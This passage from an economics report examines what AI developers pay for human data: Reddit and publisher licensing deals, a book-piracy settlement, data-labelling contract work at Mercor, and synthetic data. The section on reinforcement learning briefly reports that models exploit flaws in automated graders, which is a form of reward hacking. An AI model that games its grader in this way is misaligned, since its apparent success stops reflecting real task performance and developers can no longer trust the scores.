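The value of each extra person's data can even rise as more people contribute. Suppose a speech recogniser for a small language is worth $1,000, but works only if all 100 people who agreed to record themselves do so. Each person's recordings then have a marginal value of $1,000, because the recogniser is worthless without them. Paying everyone that much would cost $100,000, which is 100 times what the recogniser is worth. The Shapley value splits the $1,000 equally, giving each person $10. Each person has real bargaining power in this case, but the project fails if everyone uses it.

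Bergemann and colleagues describe a similar case in which patients try a new therapy while a health shock affects all of them, so no patient can tell how much of the change in her health is due to the therapy. An intermediary can separate the two effects by comparing all the reports. But it can't use the other patients' reports to work out how well the therapy works for her unless she adds her own. The intermediary therefore has to pay her the full price, and in the model it can never make a profit, even when sharing would benefit everyone.

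### Rare data

A person whose data has few substitutes is near the top of the coffee machine table. If a perfect answer would be worth $1,000 to a laboratory, data from a second patient with a rare disease adds $167, compared with 10 cents for the hundredth patient with a common disease. Recordings of a scarce language, or the judgement of one of the few experts on a subject, could be valuable for the same reason. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people also get higher prices for their data if they are harder to predict, and lower prices if other people's data reveals more about them.

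Unusual patients don't always have valuable data, though. Nottingham's patients were unusual too, and their data had a negative value. Rare data may also be worth less in total. A treatment for a disease that affects 500 people might bring in far less than one for a disease that affects 5 million, so a patient with the rarer disease could get a larger share of a much smaller amount.

Automation tends to displace many people who do similar work. When the Australian bank made Kathryn Sullivan redundant, 44 colleagues lost their jobs with her. Each of the 45 may know something useful about how customers ask for help, but if they all offered to sell that knowledge, a buyer could turn down any one of them and lose little.

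### Who should own the data?

Jones and Tonetti favour consumer ownership because firms that own data may share too little of it. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's summary of the theory, nonrival data creates increasing returns to scale because a growing economy can use the same data in more and more places.

How much the economy gains from such sharing depends on how fast the returns diminish. If two coffee machine companies each have records from 50 different households and exchange them, the share of variance each company removes rises only from 98 to 99 percent. The case for sharing is much stronger for language models, because doubling their data still noticeably improves them.

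Acemoglu and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, too much sharing. Users in their model already own their data, and the price still collapses. Ownership lets Rosa refuse an offer for her own data, but it doesn't let her stop Elena from selling. This result challenges the expectation, which they attribute to Laudon among other economists, that data markets would strike a good balance between privacy and the benefits of data. They suggest having a trusted third party transform people's data before a platform gets it, so that it no longer reveals anything about others. The two theories may well apply to different data, since a photograph of a mole probably reveals less about the neighbours than a record of where someone shops.

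Consumer ownership would also let people sell to buyers who have little data. A start-up with records from ten households would gain $7.58 from an eleventh, about 80 times what a company with a hundred would gain from one more. A household that sold to ten such start-ups could make about $76. But other households can sell to them too, and once each start-up has records from a hundred households, the marginal value falls to 10 cents per buyer, or about $1 for all ten.

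## How much do AI developers pay for existing human data, and who receives it?

AI developers copied most of their training text from the public internet for almost nothing. Since 2023 they have also bought licences from publishers, photo libraries and social networks. Unlike advertising revenue, these fees do not pay for users' attention.

### Reddit's licensing revenue per user

In February 2024, shortly before going public, Reddit disclosed licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over the next two to three years, according to 404 Media. Google was to pay $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a few months later for an estimated $70 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025).

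Reddit reports this money as "other revenue", which was $15.2 million in 2023, $114.7 million in 2024 and $140 million in 2025, according to its annual filing (Reddit, 2026). It was $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land, and $39 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Reddit, 2026). It then rose to $43 million in the second quarter and $48 million in the third, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). The total for the year to September 2026 was $166 million. Some of this revenue probably comes from subscriptions to Reddit's premium version, so the amounts below are a little too high.

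Reddit has 130.3 million daily users, and it had 514.6 million weekly users in the second quarter, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. Many of them only read, so the table also shows what would happen if the money went only to those who write, using guesses at how many there are.

| If Reddit shared the $166 million among | People | Each would get per year |
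|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 514.6 million | $0.32 |
| All daily users | 130.3 million | $1.27 |
| One in ten weekly users | 51 million | $3.23 |
| One in a hundred weekly users | 5.1 million | $32 |

Even with the amount in the last row, a displaced American worker on median pay would recover only half a percent of her lasting loss of $6,400 a year. Reddit earned about $22 per daily user from advertising over the same period, so selling posts to AI developers is still a small part of its business.

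Reddit's licensing income could also shrink soon. At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million still to earn from long-term contracts, mostly content licences. It expected to earn $118.9 million of this in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027. Investors had hoped for new contracts by July 2026, and Reddit's shares fell 21 percent in a day when it reported its results without announcing any, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Chief operating officer Jen Wong said the company was talking to its partners, and chief executive Steve Huffman declined to discuss the status of new agreements. CJR reports that Reddit has proposed a fee that rises as its posts become more important to AI answers. Reddit may well get a better deal than it has now, but a user entitled to an equal share could not have planned on any particular amount for 2027.

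Reddit can charge only for posts that developers can't easily take without paying. It blocks most automated crawlers, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped the site more than 100,000 times after claiming to have stopped. Vargas (2026) reported in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit also planned to test a login-only version, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. An individual user can delete her posts, but she can't get them back from a developer that already has a copy, and she is unlikely to sue.

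### What other owners have sold

Most of the other well-known deals also involve companies that control large collections. The table shows some of the deals Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, and what they record about payments to the people who produced the material.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported terms | Share for creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (2024) | OpenAI | Over $250 million across five years | None |
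| Dotdash Meredith, magazines (2024) | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | None |
| Shutterstock, photos and video (2021–2024) | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | $25–30 million per deal, over several years | Partial, through a royalty fund |
| Wiley, academic publisher (2024) | Anthropic, Amazon, Perplexity | $23 million | None |
| Taylor & Francis, academic publisher (2023) | Microsoft | About $10 million | Unclear |
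| Freepik, images (2024) | Unnamed AI companies | About $6 million for 200 million images | None |
| Tempus, anonymised patient data (2024) | Developers of medical AI | $200 million over three years | None |
| HarperCollins, non-fiction books (2024) | Microsoft | $5,000 per title | Half |
| Le Monde (2025) | OpenAI, Perplexity | Undisclosed | A quarter, to journalists |

OpenAI pays News Corp partly in cash and partly in credits for OpenAI's services, so journalists could not have spent all of the payment as money even if News Corp had passed it on to them. Tempus sells records of patients' illnesses and genes, which most people would recognise as personal data. It receives about $67 million a year for them, slightly more than Google pays for Reddit's data.

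Publishers have kept signing deals. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a newsletter's running count, had reached 91 public agreements by June 2026, of which 48 were for news. It records 12 deals in 2023 and 28 in 2024, mentions a dip in 2025, and projects 36 for 2026. Its claim that licensing is accelerating therefore depends on how the second half of the year turns out. Nobody knows how many private deals there are. A former Meta dealmaker told the newsletter there could be 50 to 100 for every public one. (The newsletter also says that Anthropic has never disclosed a deal, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas name it as one of Wiley's customers.)

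The number of agreements that give a developer live access to content, or require its chatbot to credit the source, rose from 2 in 2023 to 18 in 2025, and the newsletter projects 34 for 2026. Amazon, for example, pays the New York Times $20–25 million a year partly so that its assistant Alexa can summarise articles. These deals suit sellers who want a yearly income, because developers need new articles to answer questions about current events. They are less useful to people who have lost their jobs. A laid-off journalist has only her old articles, while a newspaper can supply new ones every day because it pays people to write them.

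### Who gets a share

Most known deals don't pay the people who created the data, but the exact fraction doesn't mean much. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and concluded that 7 pay creators and 17 reward only intermediaries. However, they mark several of the 17 as unclear or partial. The 17 also include a company takeover and a free public dataset, neither of which is a licence that could have paid creators. One of the 7 is Mercor's business of hiring experts, which is data work and pays by the hour for new material.

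A larger count found even less sharing. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 public deals, and only 6 of them mention sharing revenue with contributors. For 57 of the 73, nobody has disclosed an amount. The amounts that are public come to at least $677.3 million, and Jia and colleagues point out that creators' documented royalties round to zero by comparison. But the only such royalty they could put a figure on was $2,500, which appears to be the author's half of the fee for a single HarperCollins title. One book was always going to look tiny next to whole archives. (They also write that Reddit had "banked" $203 million by early 2024. That was the value of its contracts, most of which had yet to pay out.)

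Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute the pattern to the fact that one person's material is too small for an AI company to negotiate over, so the company deals with whoever has already gathered a lot of it. Platforms can sell what their users wrote because users agreed to terms of service that allow it. There are also few large buyers. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, which may give it some monopsony power, the ability of a large buyer to hold down the price it pays.

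Le Monde's journalists used their union's leverage to get a quarter of the paper's licensing revenue. Le Monde hasn't disclosed that revenue, but News Corp gets roughly $50 million a year from OpenAI, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 million. If 5,000 journalists split it (an invented number), each would get $2,500 a year, nearly 40 percent of the lasting loss of a displaced worker on median pay. Reddit earns over three times as much from licensing as News Corp gets from OpenAI, but each of its users would get far less because there are so many of them.

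### Two prices for a book

Authors are the clearest case of individuals getting a meaningful amount. Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 per title, of which the author gets $2,500.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors and publishers over books it had copied without permission. That is about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, and publishers may take part of it. The settlement is more than twice the total fees that Jia and colleagues could find in public licensing deals.

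The $3,000 reflects Anthropic's exposure to damages for downloading and keeping pirated copies, so it shouldn't be treated as the going rate for training on a book. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, a legal exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission. On that reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book might owe its author nothing beyond the royalty on an ordinary sale, though other courts may disagree.

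Both payments are also one-off. At 4 percent interest, $2,500 would earn $100 a year and $3,000 would earn $120. The American worker in the reference case needs about $102,000 to make up for twenty years of lost earnings, so she would need to have written 34 of the books in the settlement and to keep the full payment for each.

### Selling everyday life directly

Some companies buy data directly from people instead of from publishers or platforms, though not all of them want it for AI. When Amazon opened its Shopper Panel in 2020, it offered $10 a month to people who uploaded ten receipts from other shops. Facebook paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that monitored what they did on their phones, and withdrew the iPhone version in January 2019 after the news site TechCrunch revealed it. A full year of both offers would have paid a person up to $360.

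Neon, an app that recorded phone calls and sold them to AI companies, advertised much better rates, offering 30 cents a minute for calls between its users. An hour of such calls every day would earn $6,570 a year, slightly more than the American worker's lasting loss. In September 2025 people downloaded the app 75,000 times in one day. That same week, TechCrunch found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and Neon's founder took the app offline, so the yearly figure is hypothetical. Even without the security failure, buyers probably would not have kept paying $18 for an hour of ordinary conversation once they had a few million hours of it.

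People also give away the kind of recordings that such an app would have to sell. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) mentions Mozilla's Common Voice, to which people contribute speech samples, and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to have recorded. A company that wants everyday speech or chats can start with these collections.

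Prices reported by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work out at 2 to 4 cents an image for Freepik's licence and $1 to $4 a minute for unused video. A person with 10,000 photographs on her phone would get about $200 to $400 for them, once, if a buyer paid her the Freepik rate and no company took a cut. Someone who makes videos for a living could sell 100 hours of unpublished footage for about $6,000 to $24,000, and that money goes to the person who filmed it. But the deal with OpenAI and Meta that set the video price was worth only about $5 million in total, enough to cover one year's lasting loss for about 780 American workers.

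### What it would cost to write it all again

Kandpal and Raffel estimated the replacement cost of training data, which is far larger than any licence fee. They took 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and asked what it would cost to pay people to write the same amount of text from nothing. The workers in their calculation write 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They produce 1,800 words an hour, so the cost of W words is

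$3.85 × W/1,800

or about $2,140 per million words, paid once. A 70,000-word novel costs $150. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, at 40 million words, costs $85,560, whereas its publisher actually spent $32 million on the 15th edition.

At these wages, the text for a model would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, including hardware, electricity and, for some models, researchers' salaries. For DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, the ratio is 6,000. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the revenue of ten companies. It would exceed a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of them, including three for which it would exceed the full year's revenue.

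These totals are enormous but come to very little per person, because so many people wrote the text. A large training set holds roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At $2,140 per million words, that comes to $24 billion. Dividing it among five billion internet users gives each a one-time payment of about $5. Raising the wage to $20 an hour increases that payment to $25.

People who wrote more would get more. If the woman with 2,600 posts spent five minutes typing each one at 30 words a minute, she wrote 390,000 words, worth $834 at Kandpal and Raffel's rate. She would earn $33 a year by investing that at 4 percent. Someone would need to have put about 48 million words online, more than the whole *Britannica*, to cover twenty years of an American worker's losses.

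Developers won't pay these amounts for text that already exists. Even if it disappeared, they would look for something cheaper before paying for billions of hours of typing. Some collections of public domain and freely licensed text contain hundreds of billions of words or more. A model can also train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, as Kandpal and Raffel note, so a company that had to pay by the word might buy a quarter as much. Synthetic text could replace some of the rest. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of an equally useful dataset but calculate the cost of an equally large one. Much of the web is repetitive, so an equally useful dataset could be a lot smaller.

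The estimate can also be too low. Microsoft paid $5,000 for the right to train on a HarperCollins book, over 30 times the price Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for a novel. The workers in their estimate only have to type something coherent, whereas a publisher is selling a book that somebody researched and edited, and the publisher can refuse to sell.

Kandpal and Raffel chose replacement cost because they wanted to estimate what developers owe the people who did the writing. They kept the wage and the writing time low so that the total would be hard to dismiss as inflated. The method is reasonable for that purpose, although a newspaper or university has already paid some of those people once. Whether developers owe anything is a separate question. Kandpal and Raffel fairly present the opposing argument that a software engineer who learns a programming language from a blog post and gets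 a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share of it, and that a model may be learning in much the same way. They essentially reply that companies are building lucrative products on an enormous amount of unpaid work. The engineer comparison seems weaker when the model competes with the blogger, since one engineer rarely does so on any scale.

One option they suggest is a yearly royalty, a percentage of what the finished model earns. They don't propose paying everyone the replacement cost, since only the richest companies could afford it. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue that split a tenth of it equally among five billion people would pay each of them $1 a year. The developer would also have to find these people, but most web pages don't record their author in a form that a computer can read, and a name alone isn't enough to pay someone.

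## Can displaced workers earn a living by producing data for AI?

Data workers are much easier to pay than people who wrote web pages years ago, because a company has to find and hire them before it gets any data. In August 2026, the San Francisco start-up Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 a week per contractor, compared with $1,232 for the median full-time American worker.

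Mercor recruits people to train AI for developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes Mercor and its competitors Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as presenting themselves as something like Uber for people who can train AI. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, but this probably counts everyone who has signed up, whether or not they have work.

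### What the workers do

On her first project for Mercor, Katya, whose content marketing work AI had largely automated, wrote sample chatbot questions, each with an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a checklist of what makes an answer good. Each set took several hours, Josh Dzieza reports in the Verge feature that Longreads excerpted. A rubric for a letter to a landlord might give points for naming the right law and deduct them for an empty threat. Developers use rubrics to teach models and score their answers. They need rubrics less for programming, where a computer can check whether code runs, than for advertising copy, which has no such test. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam.

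Some projects accept only "stumpers", tasks that current models fail. These are hard to write because models have odd weaknesses. A model may solve advanced physics problems but tell a passenger to change between two train lines that don't connect.

Other projects build practice workplaces for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. A team of consultants or bankers gets email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and writes a hundred or more documents for an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres. One worker described several 16-hour days of this. A second team then looks for tasks that an agent gets wrong in this workplace, and writes rubrics and model answers for them.

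Simpler labelling work still exists. Ernest, an online tutor until his employer replaced him with a chatbot, listened to slowed-down recordings and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped speaking. There is also a market for robotics data, such as recordings of people doing household or factory tasks for a robot to copy.

### Pay by the hour

The job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open AI training roles on 5 December 2026. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, and typical rates ran from $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). The median for programmers was $60 (*AI Training Coding Jobs*). Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys as much as $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

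The same kind of work can pay very different rates. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance, while Volga Partners advertised $24. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) cites WIRED's reporting that Google's more skilled raters earned $18 to $22 an hour in 2025 if an outside contractor employed them and $28 to $32 if they were hired directly.

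A typical worker probably earns less than the typical listing offers. The median counts each listing once, but a listing for attorneys may fill only a few places, while one project that paid $21 an hour employed about 5,000 people. Some listings are also old, including one for a programming role that had been on the board for nine months.

### From an hourly rate to a yearly income

A year of full-time work is 2,080 hours, but data workers rarely get that many paid hours. A rough formula for yearly income is

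2,080 × w × a × b

where w is the hourly rate, a is the share of the year in which the worker has a project, and b is the share of her working time that is paid. The unpaid time includes applications, tests, interviews and waiting for tasks to appear. Suppose she has projects for half the year and gets paid for three quarters of the time she puts in. These are guesses, though they fit the accounts workers gave Dzieza. She then has 780 paid hours a year.

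| Work | Hourly rate | Full-time year | 780 paid hours | Paid hours needed to earn $6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging Instagram videos, after a pay cut | $16 | $33,280 | $12,480 | 400 |
| Rating answers for Google through a contractor | $20 | $41,600 | $15,600 | 320 |
| Median advertised role | $50 | $104,000 | $39,000 | 128 |
| Median programming role | $60 | $124,800 | $46,800 | 107 |
| Upper end of the typical range | $150 | $312,000 | $117,000 | 43 |

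At the median rate, an American who used to earn $64,000 a year would earn $39,000, about three fifths of her old pay. Most data workers are contractors, so she would also have to pay the employer's share of payroll taxes, about $2,800, and buy her own health insurance.

Mercor's payments give a rough check on these guesses. If it pays out $4 million a day, all year, each of the 30,000 contractor places pays about $48,700 a year, equal to 970 hours at $50 an hour. But contractors come and go, and if they stay six months on average, 60,000 people share the money and get about $24,000 each. Some earn much more, such as a playwright who told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month.

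The American worker in the reference case could cover her lasting loss of $6,400 a year with two and a half hours of paid data work a week at $50 an hour, or about eight at $16, on top of her new job. No other kind of data income comes close. But the work would take up her free time. If she used to earn $64,000 in 40 hours a week and now needs 48, she has replaced the money but is still worse off. Selling old posts or browsing records pays far less but takes hardly any time.

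The Philippine call centre worker could make up her lasting loss of $600 a year by working 38 hours a year at $16 an hour, but she may not get the chance. Although 96 percent of the roles on the job board are remote, only 18 percent are open to people anywhere in the world, and a firm recruiting in the Philippines could probably find workers for much less than $16 an hour.

### Cut rates and cancelled projects

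Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described the same pattern of falling pay and rising demands.

The largest known case is Musen, a project Mercor ran for Meta that had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that workers expected it to run until December 2025 and that some had already lost promised hours. Mercor ended Musen in early November and invited its workers to a new project that paid $16 an hour instead of $21. Lindsay, an illustrator who had lost 85 percent of her usual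 work in a year, found that the new project was the same job. Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on hours, but she would have needed to work 31 percent more hours to earn as much as before. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in states where the minimum wage was above $16, but that people there who were already on the project could stay.

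Pay can also fall without any change in the hourly rate. On one project, the target time for a task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Mercor tracks contractors' time with software that monitors what they do on their computers, and people who go over the target risk losing the work. Some therefore switch the software off and finish the task unpaid. A worker on $50 an hour who is paid for three and a half hours of a task that still takes eight would earn about $22 an hour.

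Because these workers are contractors, the companies don't owe them overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Plaintiffs in three class actions filed against Mercor within six months argue that it controls people so closely that they are really employees. Lawyers had brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling. Mercor's spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That describes the work fairly but doesn't address the claim about control, since few freelancers have a client who monitors their computer.

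The outcome matters to displaced workers because an employee whose project ends may be able to claim unemployment insurance. But a victory for the workers could push the work abroad. Glenn Danas, a partner at the law firm suing Mercor, points out that Uber's drivers have to be in the city they serve, whereas a data company can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay.

### Who gets hired

Many data workers have lost a job or can't find one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, new graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do data work alongside full-time jobs. Some of Mercor's contractors used to work for Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Futurism mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist laid off in 2024 who now critiques articles for Mercor. These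 accounts show that displaced workers do get hired, but not how many of the 30,000 were displaced.

The Reuters Institute notes that AI companies want people who can judge whether a text is clear and accurate, as editors do, so former journalists have a skill to sell. The companies also advertise for chefs, archivists, police sergeants, rental-counter clerks and experts in teenage humour. Still, Katya applied for dozens of projects and was accepted for three.

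The best rates for data work go to lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers, and a laid-off lawyer may earn more per hour than before. But the workers most threatened by AI and least able to adapt are mostly clerical and administrative staff, whose median pay is $1,011 a week, or about $25 an hour. If a laid-off secretary can get only general labelling work at $16 to $21 an hour, she earns less than before even for the hours she is paid.

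### How long a skill stays in demand

Developers buy data in bursts. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a firm such as Mercor, which recruits chemists. Once the chemists have produced enough for a batch, they stop and wait while the developer tests whether the data helped. The developer may then order more, ask only for organic chemists, switch to another supplier or move on to biology. The supplier often doesn't know which to expect, so it keeps a large pool of people available without guaranteeing them work.

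Demand for data on a subject can also run out because the model has learned it. A man with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work for about a year. Late in 2025, he noticed that the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He went from producing three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The same happened to his colleagues, and the project ended. When Dzieza spoke to him, he had been out of work for five months and could find openings only for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

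General skills seem to lose their value first. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the people who taught its chatbot, telling them by email that it no longer needed most of its generalists. In the same email, the company promised to hire specialists faster, Token Runner reports. Specialist skills may keep their value longer because they take years to learn, but that also makes it harder for specialists to switch subjects when demand shifts.

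Confidentiality agreements make it harder for data workers to get their next job. They often don't know which developer they are working for, and they can describe their work only in vague terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has been in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks this secrecy keeps pay down because workers can't ask for more without proof of their experience.

### Recording employees at work

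Companies can collect some of the same data from people who already have jobs. In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots to train AI agents to use computers. When an employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that this wasn't possible on a work laptop. Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. It cut about 8,000 jobs that spring and reshuffled another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

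More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the recording. By June, Meta was letting staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after some of the recordings turned out to be open to more colleagues than it had intended. The programme was still suspended in September (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Meta has said that taking part will be optional if the programme returns. Accounts conflict on whether any model was trained on the recordings.

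Reports of the dispute mention no payment for the recordings beyond ordinary salaries. If Meta had hired contractors at $16 an hour to use computers while it recorded them, 2,000 hours would have cost $32,000 per person. An employee couldn't expect to charge that much, because recording her at work takes no extra time and Meta could learn nearly the same things from her colleagues. She might still reasonably want payment for the loss of privacy and the risk of training an agent that does her job. Bosworth said he envisioned a company in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct and review them.

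### New jobs and lost jobs

On the optimistic view, data work is a new occupation with plenty of room to grow. LinkedIn ranks data annotator among the 25 fastest-growing roles in the United States. Mercor's daily payments rose from $1.5 million in November 2025 to over $4 million nine months later. Its contractors told Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent, and one doubted ever earning as much again. Axios reports that many workers think training AI may be the only way to stay relevant.

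Models also haven't been tested on much of the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 sets of test tasks for AI agents to a list of 923 American occupations and found that the tests covered 208. They covered 5 of 7 legal occupations, but only 21 of 51 in office and administrative work and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions, so even covered occupations leave much to test. Mercor sells this kind of data and therefore has an interest in finding gaps, and some of them may exist because the work is physical or because automating it wouldn't be profitable.

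Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Advisor Perspectives that he planned to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Mercor reportedly had about 30,000 contractors in February 2026 and about the same number in August. An increase of four orders of magnitude would bring the total to 300 million, more than the number of people with jobs in the United States. If the two reported counts, which are round figures, are right, the extra money went into longer hours or higher rates instead of more people.

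The economist Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote *Too Much Data*, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that jobs producing data for AI are few compared with the number of people AI will replace, and that this is the whole point of automation. Data is nonrival, meaning that using it once doesn't use it up, so a small group's work can train a model that replaces far more labour. Suppose 1,000 accountants each spend 500 hours writing tasks and rubrics, and the resulting model takes over a tenth of the work of a million accountants. The project creates half a million hours of data work once and removes 200 million hours of accounting every year. These numbers are invented, but a developer hoping to profit by replacing labour needs a roughly similar ratio. The ratio could be better for workers if models mostly did things nobody was doing before.

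Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs attributed 16,000 American job losses a month to AI. Mercor's 30,000 places would absorb less than two months of those losses, and many of the places go to people who still have other jobs. *The invisible labor of AI*, an entry for the Online Journalism Awards, puts the cost of the data and workers that Mercor supplies at an estimated $10 billion a year. This is nearly seven times what Mercor pays its contractors, so it may be a figure for the whole industry. If all of it went to workers, it would pay about 156,000 people the American median wage.

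Paying all 6.1 million Americans in the most vulnerable occupations what office workers typically earn would cost about $320 billion a year. If they all lost their jobs and found others that paid 10 percent less, making up the difference would cost about $32 billion a year, three times the estimated $10 billion. Much of that $10 billion goes to lawyers, programmers and other professionals.

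## Does synthetic data lower the price of human data?

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model or a program rather than recorded from people. For example, developers hire people to write questions, rubrics and model answers, but they can also have an AI model write them. Synthetic data can cost less than a hundredth as much per example as human data, so it could lower the price of old posts and data work. But it raises the price of some other kinds of human data.

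### How developers make it

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to rewrite existing text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model turn web pages into clear, Wikipedia-style prose or into questions and answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the search company Yandex, gives the example of a passage about Peter I founding Saint Petersburg in 1703. In one rewrite, a riverboat guide tells tourists about it, and in another, a chronicler announces it in old-fashioned language. Models learn a fact better from several versions than from the same sentence repeated. On a test of encyclopedia facts, a model trained on repeated original texts scored 59.5 percent, and one also trained on rewrites and questions scored 6.9 points higher. Rewriting is meant to preserve facts, not add them, so someone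 still has to write the original.

Programs can also generate problems whose answers a computer can check. *It's All Training* (2026) describes taking about 3,000 templates for maths problems, changing the numbers in them and recalculating the answers. People still have to provide the templates and a way of checking the answers.

A third method is to train a model on the answers of a stronger one. For example, the Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained partly on text from stronger open models. This method depends on the human data used to train the stronger model, and a company that has the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

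Models can practise tasks in simulated software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, describe copies of Airbnb and Excel in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing or build a pivot table. Engineers have to build these copies, and a good one of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. The model generates all the attempts, but people usually design the tasks and graders, and they have to revise the graders many times because models find ways to exploit flaws in them. A task is also useful only while its difficulty suits the model. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since it learns nothing from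 a task it always fails. Once it succeeds about 70 percent of the time, they may replace the task with a harder one.

### Substitutes and complements

If synthetic data can do the same job as human data, nobody will pay much more for the human version. Suppose a synthetic example costs c, and it takes k of them to do as much good as one human example. A buyer will then pay at most

k × c

for the human example.

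For ordinary writing, k may be close to 1. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites prices for a small model of 5 cents per million tokens read and 8 cents per million written. Having the model rewrite the 2,600 posts of the woman in the earlier example would cost about 7 cents, compared with $834 for people to retype them. A more expensive model might not do much better, since Kang and colleagues found that larger models don't necessarily produce better training text than small ones. A developer that only wants more everyday English therefore has little reason to offer her more than 7 cents for ten years of posts.

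For harder tasks, k can be much larger. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models to check claims and answer questions about a text, and estimated how many synthetic examples it took to match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. The table uses their median estimates divided by 200 and an assumed cost of 1 cent per synthetic example, roughly what Banerjee and colleagues paid for a different kind of example.

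| Task (dataset) | Synthetic examples per human one | Most a buyer would pay | Time this buys at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 1.2 | 1 cent | 3 seconds |
| Applying a text to a new situation (ROPES) | 30 | 30 cents | 1 minute |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (WANLI) | 85 | 85 cents | 3 minutes |
| Questions about fairy tales (FairyTaleQA) | 185 | $1.85 | 7 minutes |

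These ceilings are rough. Ashok and May used GPT-3.5, an old model, to write the synthetic examples, and a better one would probably lower k. They also measured the benefit of the first 200 human examples, and later ones would presumably add less.

Synthetic data can also make human data more valuable. Suppose a developer gains 50 cents from each new accounting problem it trains on. No accountant will write one for 50 cents. But if a generator can turn her problem into 99 variants at a cent each, the 100 problems together are worth $50 to the developer. After it pays 99 cents for the variants, it could give her up to $49. The generator is a complement to her work, because she becomes more valuable as it gets cheaper or better. (The example isn't far-fetched, as *It's All Training* describes expanding each passage of source text a hundredfold.)

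But she won't necessarily get $49. If plenty of accountants would write a problem for $20, the price will be about $20 regardless of what the developer gains. And a developer that wants 100,000 problems needs people to write only 1,000 of them.

### Model collapse

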